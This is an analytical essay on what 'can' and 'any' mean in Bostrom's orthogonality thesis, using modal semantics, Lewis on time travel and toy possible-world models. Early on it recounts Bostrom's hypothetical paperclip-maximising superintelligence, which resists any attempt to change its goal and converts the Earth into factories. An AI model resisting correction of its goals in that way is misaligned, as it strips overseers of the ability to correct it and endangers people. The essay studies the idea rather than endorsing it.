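# What "can" means in the claim that a mind can have any goal

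## The claim that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal

The orthogonality thesis, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is roughly the claim that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its standard form, on which an agent of nearly any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where a mind's position along one axis does not limit its position along the other.

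This is a modal claim, meaning a claim about what is possible or necessary. Someone can accept it without believing that an AI with a bizarre goal exists or that anyone will ever build one. People use "could" in several senses, and the thesis is close to trivial in some of them and doubtful in others.

### Intelligence, final goals and paperclips

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A highly intelligent agent in this sense is good at working out what will happen and which actions would get it what it wants, but its wants need not be reasonable. Bostrom borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain due on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future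 Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still predict and plan flawlessly, which is all that intelligence in this sense requires.

John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on the book in which Bostrom restated the thesis, likens Bostrom's notion of intelligence to economists' notion of rationality. Economists do not judge people's aims, so a person devoted to counting blades of grass can be as rational as anyone. Bostrom's notion also includes great skill at achieving those aims.

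To a degree, the definition settles the question by stipulation. If "intelligent" included good judgement about what is worth wanting, a brilliant agent with a worthless goal would be a contradiction. Bostrom uses the thin definition because he wants to predict what machines would do, and a machine that falls short of some richer standard of reason may still be very powerful. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI systems pursue the right goals, argues more bluntly that if an agent can build shells around stars to capture their energy, refusing to call it intelligent does not make it any weaker.

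A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Most people file a tax return only to stay out of trouble, so filing it is not one of their final goals. Danaher observes that Bostrom's book never defines the term and offers his own definition, in which everything else the agent does serves its final goals. This definition fits a machine with one explicit objective better than it fits a person. Bostrom had already granted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might not have a top goal.

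That earlier paper also contains the field's stock example, the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. By superintelligence he meant an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. He imagined well-meaning programmers making a bad mistake in designing the goal system. The machine then converts the Earth, and later growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, without any malice. The example is useful because the goal is pointless, and in 2012 Bostrom added two similar goals, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi for ever.

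### The assurance that the thesis answers

Bostrom concludes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence "will necessarily share" values such as curiosity, humility and concern for others. The possibility that it won't needs defending because these values seem like ones any great mind would reach in time, and many people find it natural to think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good, or would at least notice that making endless paperclips is pointless and stop.

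The word "necessarily" matters here, and philosophers have a standard device for making it exact. A possible world is a complete way things could be. The actual world is one of them, and another is just like it except that you skipped breakfast this morning. A claim is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. With $\Box$ for "in every possible world" and $\Diamond$ for "in some possible world", it follows for any claim $p$ that

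$$\neg\Box p \;\leftrightarrow\; \Diamond\neg p .$$

In words, $p$ fails to be necessary exactly when it could be false. Now let $p$ be "every superintelligence is good". The assurance, taken as a claim of necessity, is $\Box p$, and one possible world that contains a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is enough to refute it. How rare or remote such worlds are makes no difference. The orthogonality thesis generalises the example. For nearly every level of intelligence $i$ and nearly every final goal $g$,

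$$\Diamond\,\exists x\,\big(\text{intelligence}(x)=i \;\wedge\; \text{goal}(x)=g\big),$$

that is, some possible world contains an agent $x$ with that intelligence and that goal.

Arbital's entry gives the thesis the same structure, "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", and contrasts it with "inevitablist" views. On one such view, an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. The entry then gives two reasons to care about the thesis: people can build a nice AI, and they can also try and fail, in which case the AI will not become nice by itself. Both reasons concern what people can build, but a design can be possible without anybody being able to find it, so the existence claim alone is not enough to support either one.

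### The wording of the thesis, phrase by phrase

Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis is about "possible agents", meaning agents that exist in some possible world. Most of them never exist in ours. A survey of actual human, animal and artificial minds could therefore find none that values paperclips without refuting the thesis. Finding one would immediately support the thesis, since anything that actually exists is possible.

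According to the same sentence, these agents can "freely vary" along the two axes. On Bostrom's graph, this means that hardly any point is empty. Some points may still have many more agents than others, and an agent's intelligence may still be a clue to its goals. Similarly, adults of almost any height come from almost any country, though average heights differ between countries. Many readers nevertheless take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, documents. On a statistics question site, the most popular answers explain "orthogonal" as "not correlated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also reports two small polls its author ran on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak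 one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, some respondents may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict implication", and an early comment may have influenced the second poll. Still, readers seem to interpret the name differently.

Bostrom writes only "could" in his abstract, but adds "in principle" in the formal statement. The phrase sets aside obstacles without specifying which ones. An engineer who says we could in principle bridge the Atlantic is ignoring the cost, but presumably not the strength of steel. A mathematician who says we could in principle write out every possible game of chess is ignoring even the size of the universe.

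Bostrom narrows this down by describing each point on the graph as a "logically possible artificial agent", subject to a few weak constraints. For example, a mind with hardly any memory may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, which is one reason Bostrom writes "more or less". Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, given what the words mean. Even a perpetual motion machine is logically possible, because it would break a law of physics but no law of logic.

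The plainest evidence of what Bostrom meant is in the paper's fourth footnote. He writes there that the thesis implies that almost any combination of goal and intelligence is "logically possible". It does not imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who already knew how to make it intelligent. Later writers have often kept to this reading. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing optimisation in AI systems, restates the thesis as the claim that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals "without contradiction".

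Something can be logically possible but forbidden by physics, physically possible but beyond anyone's skill to build, or buildable but ruinously expensive. Each stronger sense of "can" is a further claim that needs its own argument. In the footnote, Bostrom affirms only logical possibility and says he is not claiming that such minds would be easy to build. He does not settle which of the senses in between the thesis covers. His colleague Stuart Armstrong goes further in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals "can exist in our universe", some as impractical theoretical constructions and others as physically possible machines. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very broad range of goals.

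### Two remarks about building

Shortly before he states the thesis, Bostrom writes that it would be "easier to create an AI with simple goals" than one with human-like values and dispositions. This remark is easy to confuse with the thesis. He returns to it in his conclusions, where he writes that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build than one that cares about human welfare.

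These claims about construction compare how much work two projects would take. Facts about which agents are logically possible could not establish them, because two designs that are equally free of contradiction may differ enormously in how hard they are to build. The claims also conflict slightly with the idea that intelligence and goals vary freely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that if simple goals are easier to create, then being an artificial intelligence is fairly strongly related to having a certain kind of goal, though not in a comforting way.

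Evidence also bears on the remarks, but not on the thesis. If a programmer has to write the goal into the code, "make paperclips" surely takes fewer lines than "care about people as a decent person does". But developers train language models on an enormous body of human writing, and Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that such systems absorb human values from the text along with human knowledge. If he is right, human values may well be easier to give a language model than a simple goal, the reverse of Bostrom's comparison, but the claim about logical possibility is unaffected. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models. That conclusion makes sense if the thesis is about how such systems turn out, but it does not follow if the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are free of contradiction.

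### Equivocation

To equivocate is to use a word in one sense at one point in an argument and in another sense at the next, so that the argument looks valid and is not. Take a bicycle lock with four numbered dials:

> Any passer-by can open this lock. A lock that any passer-by can open is no protection. So this lock is no protection.

The first premise is true if "can open" means that in some possible world the passer-by happens to turn the dials to the right number. Nothing about the dials or the passer-by's fingers rules that out. The second premise is true if "can open" means that the passer-by could open the lock whenever they chose. They could not do that, because there are 10,000 combinations and they don't know which is right. No single reading makes both premises true, so the argument does not show that the bicycle is unsafe.

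"An AI can have any goal" means only that an AI with any given goal could exist. A pessimist may misread it as a claim about probability, reasoning that since most goals would be terrible for us, an AI will almost certainly have a terrible one. An optimist may misread it as a claim about what we know how to make, and conclude that we can give an AI a good goal.

Critics of the thesis often notice the shift from what is possible to what is likely, and object to the claim about what is likely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, concedes that "in theory, yes", one could pair any degree of intelligence with an arbitrarily stupid value system. But he holds that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be more compassionate, and human compassion reaches further than that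 of most other mammals. This is weak evidence about artificial minds, because these animals share an evolutionary history that no machine has. It is still relevant to which values minds tend to develop, and the mere possibility of a paperclip maximiser does not rebut it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, also grants that there could be a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips. But he rejects the thesis "in its practically-relevant version", arguing that education has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* replied that Aaronson takes the thesis to claim more than it does. According to the commenter, the thesis is only that intelligence and goals need not be connected, and in real systems they may well be. That is a correct account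 of Bostrom's wording, but it is no objection to Aaronson, who had said which version he was rejecting. His version also bears more directly on how worried to be about AI.

So the short sentence "an AI can have any goal" may express at least four different claims:

1. For any goal, the idea of a highly intelligent AI that pursues it contains no contradiction. This is false if skill at planning logically excludes wanting certain things.
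2. For any goal, the laws of nature allow a highly intelligent AI that pursues it. This is false if some combination would need more computation than the universe can supply.
3. For any goal, certain people could build a highly intelligent AI that pursues it, on purpose, with the knowledge and resources they have or could get. This is false if suitable designs exist but those people have no way to find them.
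4. For any goal, some run of a given training method would produce a highly intelligent AI that pursues it. This is false if the method leaves certain goals behind, or shuts certain goals out, whatever the developers feed into it.

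## How "can" depends on which facts are held fixed

English uses the one word "can" for all four of these claims. In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977) argued that "can" has a single meaning, which the context of the conversation completes by supplying a body of facts. She rejected the view that the word is ambiguous, as "bank" is, with separate logical, physical and other senses. Kaufmann, in *Perspectives on possibility modals*, proposes to amend Kratzer's account but still describes it as the standard one, with a possible exception for talk about abilities.

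### "In view of"

*Modality* (2011), a handbook article, illustrates the argument with the sentence "John may watch TV". A speaker could be reporting that John has permission or guessing about his habits. The permission might come from his father, his mother, or the rules of a dormitory or prison. A theory that gave "may" a separate sense for each use would need an endless list of senses. It would also have to treat it as a coincidence that words for "must" in Malay and Cairene Arabic, which are unrelated languages, can express both an obligation and a conclusion from evidence, as the English word can.

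Speakers can also say which facts they have in mind, as in "In view of his father's orders, John may watch TV." If "may" already meant "has his father's permission to", the opening phrase would be redundant. It isn't, so the "may" in that sentence must be neutral. A language with a neutral "may" needs no others, because listeners can work out the missing phrase when speakers omit it.

"Can" also has the same meaning in "In view of the laws of nature, an AI can have any goal" and "In view of the methods engineers now have, an AI can have any goal," yet one sentence may be true while the other is false. Two people who argue over "An AI can have any goal," without an opening phrase, may each have a different phrase in mind.

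Kratzer's definition uses possible worlds. Treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. The modal base is a function $f$ that assigns to each world $w$ a set of propositions $f(w)$, the facts that the speaker holds fixed. It has to be a function because the facts vary from world to world: engineers know more in some worlds than in others. The worlds in which all of those propositions are true make up the intersection $\bigcap f(w)$. Then

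$$\text{“can } p\text{” is true at } w \;\leftrightarrow\; p \text{ is true in at least one world in } \textstyle\bigcap f(w).$$

Something can be the case if it is true in at least one world where the fixed facts hold, which means it is compatible with those facts. It must be the case if it is true in every such world, which means it follows from them.

Some sentences need a further ingredient. *Modality and Language*, an encyclopedia entry, has the example of a city that forbids double parking and fines anyone who does it. Robin has double-parked, so "Robin must pay a fine" is true. But in the worlds where everyone obeys the traffic laws nobody double-parks, and so nobody pays a fine for it. Kratzer's solution was to keep the facts apart from the ideals. The modal base contains the fact that Robin double-parked. A second set of propositions, the ordering source, contains the traffic laws,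 and it ranks the worlds that the modal base leaves open. One world ranks at least as high as another if every ideal that holds in the other holds in it too. "Must" then concerns all the best worlds, and "can" concerns at least one of them. (This assumes that there always are best worlds. Menéndez-Benito (2007), in *Quick Introduction to the Semantics of Modals*, points out that Kratzer's own definition is more complicated because it avoids the assumption.)

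The ideals may be laws, somebody's aims, or a view of how things normally go. The ordering source may also be empty, in which case every world that fits the facts counts equally. This is plain possibility, the kind that Bostrom's thesis concerns.

### One sentence in six worlds

Suppose a small company is about to build its first AI, and there are only six possible worlds. In all six, the AI is highly intelligent.

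| World | Our laws of nature hold | The team has only today's methods | The team uses its usual training | The AI's final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | no | no | no | making paperclips |
| $w_2$ | yes | no | no | making paperclips |
| $w_3$ | yes | yes | no | making paperclips |
| $w_4$ | yes | yes | no | curing disease |
| $w_5$ | yes | yes | yes | curing disease |
| $w_6$ | yes | yes | yes | winning praise |

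In $w_1$ the AI runs on a processor that completes infinitely many steps in a second. In $w_2$ physics is normal, but the team has a design from several centuries in the future. In $w_3$ and $w_4$ the team writes the goal into the program by hand instead of using its usual training. This goes as planned in $w_4$, but in $w_3$ a programmer forgets to delete a paperclip goal left over from a test. In the last two worlds the team trains the AI as usual, which sometimes produces an AI that wants to cure disease and sometimes one that wants praise. These examples are invented, so they are not evidence of what real training does.

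If the speaker holds nothing fixed, all six worlds are open, and the sentence "The AI can have paperclips as its final goal" is true because of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Fixing the laws of nature removes $w_1$, but the sentence is still true. Fixing the team's methods as well removes $w_2$, and the sentence is then true only because of $w_3$. If the speaker also fixes the fact that the team will use its usual training, only $w_5$ and $w_6$ remain, and the sentence is false.

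"Can" has meant the same thing throughout. The corresponding sentence about winning praise is true at every stage, because $w_6$ is never removed.

### Which way the inferences run

Let $F$ and $G$ be two sets of facts, where $G$ contains everything in $F$ and perhaps more. Write $W_F$ for the set of worlds in which all the facts in $F$ hold, and $W_G$ likewise. A world in which all of $G$ holds is automatically one in which all of $F$ holds, so $W_G \subseteq W_F$. If $p$ is true somewhere in the smaller set, it is true somewhere in the larger one. Hence

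$$\text{can}_G\, p \;\rightarrow\; \text{can}_F\, p, \qquad\qquad \neg\,\text{can}_F\, p \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{can}_G\, p .$$

A "can" is narrow if the speaker holds many facts fixed, so that few worlds are left, and wide if the speaker holds few facts fixed. Whatever can happen in the narrow sense can also happen in the wide sense, so whatever cannot happen in the wide sense cannot happen in the narrow sense either. Neither inference works in reverse. In the model, the laws of nature allow the AI to want paperclips, but it cannot want them once the team's usual training is also held fixed.

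This rule determines when evidence about one reading of the orthogonality thesis bears on another. If the idea of a brilliant paperclip maximiser contained a contradiction, no such agent could exist or be built. Training a paperclip maximiser by ordinary methods would prove that the idea is consistent and that physics permits it. But developers could not use a proof of consistency to predict what their next training run will produce, and the failure of every training method to produce a paperclip maximiser would not show that the idea is incoherent. Armstrong's claim that humans could build human-level AI with a very broad range of goals, if they could build it at all, is therefore more informative than his claim that such agents can exist in our universe. If people can build human-level AI, the first claim implies that agents with those goals and that level of intelligence can exist.

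The rule also applies to the word "any". As a speaker fixes more facts, the set of goals an AI can have may shrink, but it cannot grow. Bostrom's "more or less any" allows for a few exceptions. The thesis might therefore be true on the logical reading, if that excludes only a handful of goals, and false on a narrower reading that excludes most of them.

All of this holds only for plain possibility. With an ordering source, adding a fact can turn a "cannot" into a "can". Suppose that the speaker fixes the laws and the team's methods, which leaves $w_3$ to $w_6$, and also ranks worlds by whether the programmers avoid careless mistakes. Then $w_3$ ranks below the others, no best world contains a paperclip maximiser, and "the AI can want paperclips" is false. If the speaker also fixes the fact that a programmer left the test goal in, only $w_3$ remains, so it is the best world and the sentence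 is true.

A manager who says that a system can't do something often means that it can't if everyone has done their job. The manager may be right, but that gives no reason to think that the laws of nature, or even the company's own methods, rule it out.

### What each reading holds fixed

On the logical reading, the speaker holds nothing fixed except what the words mean, and all six worlds in the model count as possible. The nomological reading also holds the laws of nature fixed. The practical reading adds what certain people know and the time, money and equipment they have or could get. The practical reading is incomplete until the speaker says which people, since a large laboratory and a student with a laptop can build different things, as can engineers in this decade and the next.

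On the training reading, the method is held fixed, and "can" means that some run of it would produce the AI. This reading need not imply the practical one, although it did in the model. A run of a well-known method might require more computing power than anyone could pay for, in which case the method could produce the AI but no people could use it to do so. The training reading still implies the nomological one, because the laws of nature allow whatever a real run of the method could produce.

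The practical reading concerns what people could bring about on purpose, which takes more than compatibility with the facts. Kaufmann imagines Mary, a very shaky singer who wants to sing "First Love". It is possible that she will sing it recognisably, since she might get lucky, but most people would deny that she can. Similarly, the methods of the team in $w_3$ allow a paperclip maximiser, but the team ends up with one only because somebody forgot to delete a line.

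Philosophers disagree about what an ability requires beyond the possibility of succeeding by luck. Whatever the answer, the narrow "can" implies the wide one, because if people are able to do something on purpose, then they do it in some world with the same facts. The practical "cannot" needs more care, because a company that cannot build a paperclip maximiser on purpose might still build one by accident. The paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's original story was an accident.

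### The ape, the man and Finnish

The philosopher David Lewis reached much the same view a year before Kratzer's paper, while defending the possibility of time travel. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) wrote that to say something can happen is to say that its happening is "compossible with certain facts", meaning that it and those facts could all hold together. Context determines which facts, though sometimes not very exactly.

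Lewis illustrates this with speaking Finnish. An ape can't speak Finnish, because the facts about its larynx and nervous system rule it out. The corresponding facts about Lewis don't, so in that sense he can. But he warns the reader not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he has never learnt the language. He can speak Finnish given only the facts about his anatomy, but he can't once his lack of training is included.

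*Contextualism and Ability*, a set of course notes, compares this with "I packed everything". Said before a flight, the sentence is true if the traveller packed everything they meant to take, even if their bicycle is still at home. Context limits "can" to certain possible worlds in the same way that it limits "everything" to certain things.

Lewis adds that replacing "can" with another word does not help. "Able", "capacity", "power" and "potentiality" all shift with the context just as "can" does. Rewriting "an AI can have any goal" as "an AI is capable of having any goal" therefore makes the claim no more precise. It becomes more precise only if the writer states which facts are held fixed.

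In the time-travel case, a man called Tim travels back to 1920 and, one winter day in 1921, lies in wait to shoot his grandfather. He has a fine rifle, plenty of practice and a clear shot from twenty yards. Given those facts, he can kill his grandfather. But his grandfather died in bed in 1957, and given that fact, Tim can't. Lewis thinks either way of speaking is reasonable, as long as one chooses between them. The mistake is to switch back and forth and conclude that time travel leads to a contradiction.

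Lewis accuses fatalists of a similar trick. He was not going to vote Republican the following autumn, and a fatalist argues that he could not have done so because it was already true in 1548 that he wouldn't. Lewis replies that this is really a fact about the future, stated as if it were about the past, and that we leave such facts out when we ask what someone can do. If a speaker held every fact fixed, past and future, the actual world would be the only possible one, and nothing could happen except what does happen. "No AI can have paperclips as its goal, because none ever will" is fatalism of this kind, and it would be a bad argument even if the prediction were right.

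### Objections to Lewis

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis to hold that, relative to certain facts, someone can do something if and only if those facts are logically compatible with their doing it. Garrett objects that "not all compatibilities yield abilities" and gives three counterexamples. He has never learnt Finnish, but there is no logical contradiction in speaking a language one has never learnt. There is also no logical contradiction in an ape with an ordinary ape's larynx speaking Finnish. Lewis's test therefore wrongly implies that both Garrett and the ape can speak Finnish. Finally, Garrett's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Trump's being President, so the test implies that he can speak Finnish relative to that fact, which is absurd.

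The first two counterexamples have a fairly easy answer. When people say that an ape can't speak Finnish, they hold fixed both the shape of its larynx and the laws that connect larynxes with sounds. Together, these rule out the ape's speaking Finnish. Garrett's case requires holding fixed similar facts about how human beings come to know languages. Lewis didn't say this, but he can do so without changing his theory.

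The example of the President is harder to answer. A defender of Lewis can reply that no ordinary conversation holds fixed only the fact that Trump is President, and that if one did, "can" would mean only that Garrett's speaking Finnish is consistent with that fact. This reply seems right, but it leaves the theory relying on an unexplained notion of relevance, and it concedes that compatibility alone is too weak for ability. This does not harm the orthogonality thesis on the logical and nomological readings, where the thesis requires only that certain agents be possible, but it does matter on the practical reading. Someone could list many facts about an AI company, such as its address and the size of its buildings, observe that none of them rules out an AI with some particular goal, and conclude that the company can build one. The list supports that conclusion only if it includes the facts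 that affect which goals the company's AIs end up with.

James Van Cleve, whom Garrett quotes, raises a different objection, using the example of a man menaced by a crocodile. If no choice of which facts to hold fixed is better than any other, then the man can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, "and that would be the end of the matter". Nothing would settle whether he can escape all things considered.

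Garrett thinks that Lewis would accept this, since Lewis's theory has no place for an absolute "can". If "all things considered" means considering every fact, including how the encounter ends, then the man can escape only if he does escape, which is the fatalist's conclusion. So a useful verdict has to leave some facts out. Lewis also need not grant Van Cleve's assumption that no fact is better than any other, because facts can be better or worse for a purpose. A man deciding whether to run needs to consider the distance to the nearest tree, his own speed and the crocodile's. The fact that human beings in general have legs is too little to go on, and he can't use the date of his death because he doesn't know it.

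Garrett sees two options. One is to keep the idea that "can" is relative to facts but replace the test of compatibility, and the other is to give up the relativity. Kaufmann takes the first. She adds a third ingredient to Kratzer's two, a set of propositions whose truth is under the agent's control. "Can" then requires that some course of action open to the agent guarantee the result. No course of action open to Mary guarantees a recognisable "First Love", so she can't sing it. When no one's choices are at issue, Kaufmann's definition reduces to plain compatibility, so the logical and nomological readings stay the same.

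Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, a fiftieth-anniversary review of Lewis's paper, agrees that "can" depends on context but denies that this solves the puzzle about Tim. The puzzle arises even within a single sense of the word, the one we use when deciding what to do. In that sense, we can walk across the room but not across the ocean. Wasserman discusses Kadri Vihvelin's view that people can do something in this sense only if they would succeed, or at least might, if they tried. Tim would fail however often he tried, so on this view he can't kill Grandfather. Wasserman accepts that conclusion but still finds it puzzling. Tom, who is down the street, is an equally good shot with the same make of rifle, and his intended victim is not related to him. Tom can kill his victim, yet Tim faces no physical obstacle that Tom doesn't also face. Wasserman's tentative answer is that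 having the ability to do something partly consists in the act being compatible with one's own causal history.

Wasserman has shown that people may still have a real disagreement after they agree on the sense of a word. Two people might agree to talk only about what today's engineers can build on purpose and still disagree about whether those engineers can build a superintelligence that wants paperclips, though they would at least be disagreeing about the same question.

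### What can be so and what might be so

In every example so far except the guess about John's habits, "can" depends on how things are, whether or not anyone knows it. Kratzer calls this kind of possibility circumstantial. By contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines epistemic possibility as what may be true given constraints involving knowledge, justification or rationality, as in "Given what we know about the weather, it might rain tomorrow".

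Kratzer separates the two with a pair of sentences about hydrangeas, in a passage that Menéndez-Benito quotes. She imagines acquiring land in a faraway country and finding that the soil and climate are much like those at home, where hydrangeas flourish. "Hydrangeas can grow here" is then true, whether or not there are any. But if she also knows that the country has never had any contact with Asia or America and that its vegetation is altogether different from ours, "There might be hydrangeas growing here" is false, because she can be sure that there aren't any, even though the soil would support them.

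The reverse can also happen. Suppose the soil contains something that kills hydrangeas, and the new owner has not tested it or looked round the garden. For all the owner knows, hydrangeas might be growing there, although they can't grow there. So neither claim implies the other. The implication rule applies only when one set of facts contains the other, and here neither set contains the other. The facts about the soil include some that nobody knows, and the owner's evidence may include the history of the country's trade, which makes no difference to what the soil will support.

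English only partly marks this distinction. According to *Modality and Language*, "might" is most natural in epistemic claims, while "can" does not fit them easily. "Sandy can be home" is an odd way to guess where Sandy is, but "Sandy cannot be home" is a normal conclusion to draw from dark windows. "Could" allows both readings. "Hydrangeas could grow here" is most naturally about the soil, and "Sandy could be home" is a guess. Bostrom uses "could" in his statement of the thesis. Because "cannot" can be epistemic, two people may both be right when one says that an AI can want paperclips and the other says it can't. The first may mean that such an AI is possible, and the second that tests on a particular system have ruled it out.

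This makes it easy to slide from the orthogonality thesis to something quite different:

> An AI could have any goal. So this AI could have any goal. So, for all we know, it has whatever goal you name.

The first sentence is about which agents are possible, and the last is about what we know of one of them. The middle sentence hides this shift because it can mean either that somebody could have made this AI with a different goal or that we can't tell which goal it has. The same reasoning fails for telephone numbers, since you know your own number even though a telephone can have any number the network allows.

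In the six-world model, suppose that $w_5$ is the actual world. Suppose also that the company knows the laws of nature and its own methods, and knows that it used its usual training. This knowledge rules out every world except $w_5$ and $w_6$. For all the company knows, the AI might want praise, but the company can rule out that it wants paperclips, even though the company's methods could have produced an AI that does. An outsider who doesn't know how the company made the AI can't rule out $w_3$ or $w_4$ either, so for all the outsider knows, the AI might want paperclips. *Modality and Language* mentions work by Ian Hacking, Paul Teller and Keith DeRose on complications of this sort, and notes that the context may specify whose knowledge counts.

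The move from "can" to "might" would be legitimate for someone who knew only that an AI was highly intelligent. If the logical version of the thesis is true, this knowledge rules out hardly any goals, so as far as that person knows, the AI might have nearly any goal. But every real observer knows more than this, since even someone who has only read about a new system in a newspaper knows that humans built it in a world with our laws of nature, and probably knows something about how they built it.

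## What "any" ranges over: goals, minds and designs

Two people can agree on which facts to hold fixed and still mean different things by "any" in "An AI can have any goal". One may mean that for every goal there is some possible AI that has it. The other may mean that engineers could give a single design whichever goal they liked.

### Taking any card

If a conjuror fans out a pack and tells you that you can take any card, you can't walk off with the whole pack. Let $x$ range over the cards, and let $\Diamond$ mean "in some permitted world". The conjuror's offer is the formula on the left, and the one on the right would give you the pack:

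$$\forall x\,\Diamond\,\text{take}(x) \qquad\qquad \Diamond\,\forall x\,\text{take}(x)$$

The left-hand formula requires a permitted world for each card, possibly a different world each time. The right-hand formula requires a single permitted world in which you take every card. Similarly, "An AI can have any goal" does not mean that an AI can have every goal at once.

Linguists call this the free-choice use of "any", a term that goes back indirectly to the philosopher Zeno Vendler. *Each, Every, and All* (2012), a blog post on Vendler's work, quotes his comparison of "Any doctor will tell you" to a "blank warranty". You fill in the name, and the speaker vouches for what that doctor will do. Once you have chosen, "any loses its point", which is why "He took any one" is not English. The orthogonality thesis works the same way. You name a goal, and the defender vouches that some possible mind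 has it. You are only choosing an example. The thesis doesn't promise that the AI's builders, or the AI itself, get to choose its goal, though the sentence may suggest this.

Kadmon and Landman (1993), in *Any*, treated the word as a kind of indefinite article that also widens the range of cases. As van der Auwera (2024) explains their idea in *Any and its 'free choice'*, "An owl hunts mice" allows for exceptions, while "Any owl hunts mice" may include old and sick owls, and so makes a stronger claim. "Any final goal" similarly includes goals that nobody would think of unprompted, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom's "more or less" then narrows the range by an unstated amount.

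The owl sentence generalises about a kind of animal. Van der Auwera points out that "I can beat any of you" does not generalise about a kind, and that Kadmon and Landman left such sentences for a later paper, which apparently never appeared. *On universal Free Choice items* (Menéndez-Benito 2010) describes a rival proposal by the linguist Veneeta Dayal, in which "any" works like "every" but ranges over possible individuals. Her proposal suits the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible agents.

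These theories differ on where the "every" in the meaning comes from, but most of their proponents accept the left-hand formula as the meaning of the conjuror's offer. Menéndez-Benito argues that it is too weak. In the card game Canasta, a player in a certain position may take either the whole discard pile or none of it. Suppose the pile consists of the queen of hearts and the ace of spades. There is a permitted world in which the player takes both, so for each card there is a permitted world in which the player takes it. The formula is therefore true, yet it is false that the player can take any of the cards. She concludes that the formula must also require, for each card or combination of cards, a permitted world in which the player takes that and nothing else. Giannakidou and Quer, who studied similar words in Greek, Catalan and Spanish, find her overall analysis inadequate, but the Canasta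 example is evidence against the simple formula whichever theory of the word is right.

Goals can come bundled in the same way. Suppose every superintelligence had to value its own survival as an end in itself, and could have any one further goal. For each goal, some possible superintelligence would have it, but none would care only about paperclips. Since Bostrom's examples are machines with a "sole fundamental goal", his thesis needs the stronger meaning. From here on, an agent's "goal" means everything it pursues as an end in itself, taken together.

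### Four claims about minds and designs

A design is a plan for building a mind. It may fix the mind's goal or leave it open. Say that a design $d$ accepts a goal $g$ if there could be a highly intelligent mind of that design with that goal. "An AI can have any goal" may then express any of these claims:

- (a) For each goal, some possible highly intelligent mind has it: $\forall g\,\Diamond\exists x\,(\text{intelligent}(x)\wedge\text{goal}(x)=g)$.
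- (b) One design accepts every goal: $\exists d\,\forall g\;\text{accepts}(d,g)$.
- (c) Every design accepts every goal: $\forall d\,\forall g\;\text{accepts}(d,g)$.
- (d) Each possible highly intelligent mind could come to have any goal and still be highly intelligent: $\forall x\,\forall g\,\Diamond\,\text{comes-to-have}(x,g)$, where $x$ ranges over such minds.

Hotel keys have the same structure. Under (a), every room has a key that opens it. Under (b), a master key opens every room. Under (c), every key opens every room. Under (d), a locksmith could recut any key to fit any room.

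Claim (c) implies (b), because if every design accepts every goal, then at least one does (assuming there are any designs). Claim (b) implies (a), because if one design accepts every goal, then each goal belongs to some possible mind. Claim (d) also implies (a), as long as highly intelligent minds are possible. None of the reverse implications holds, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are only three goals and three designs, all for highly intelligent machines. The Counter maximises some physical quantity that its programmers specify, and cannot represent opinions. The Copy reproduces the mind of a devoted doctor. The Pupil learns from applause and comes to want only applause.

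| Design | Making paperclips | Curing disease | Winning praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Counter | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| The Copy | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| The Pupil | refuses | refuses | accepts |

Every column contains an "accepts", so (a) is true. No row contains only "accepts", so (b) and (c) are false. If a mind keeps its design for life, no Copy will ever want paperclips, so (d) is also false.

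Teaching the Counter to represent opinions would change its "refuses" to "accepts" and make (b) true. It would not affect (c) or (d), because the Copy and the Pupil would be as limited as before. Even a table with nine "accepts" would not prove (d), since each machine's goal might be impossible to change once its builders had switched it on.

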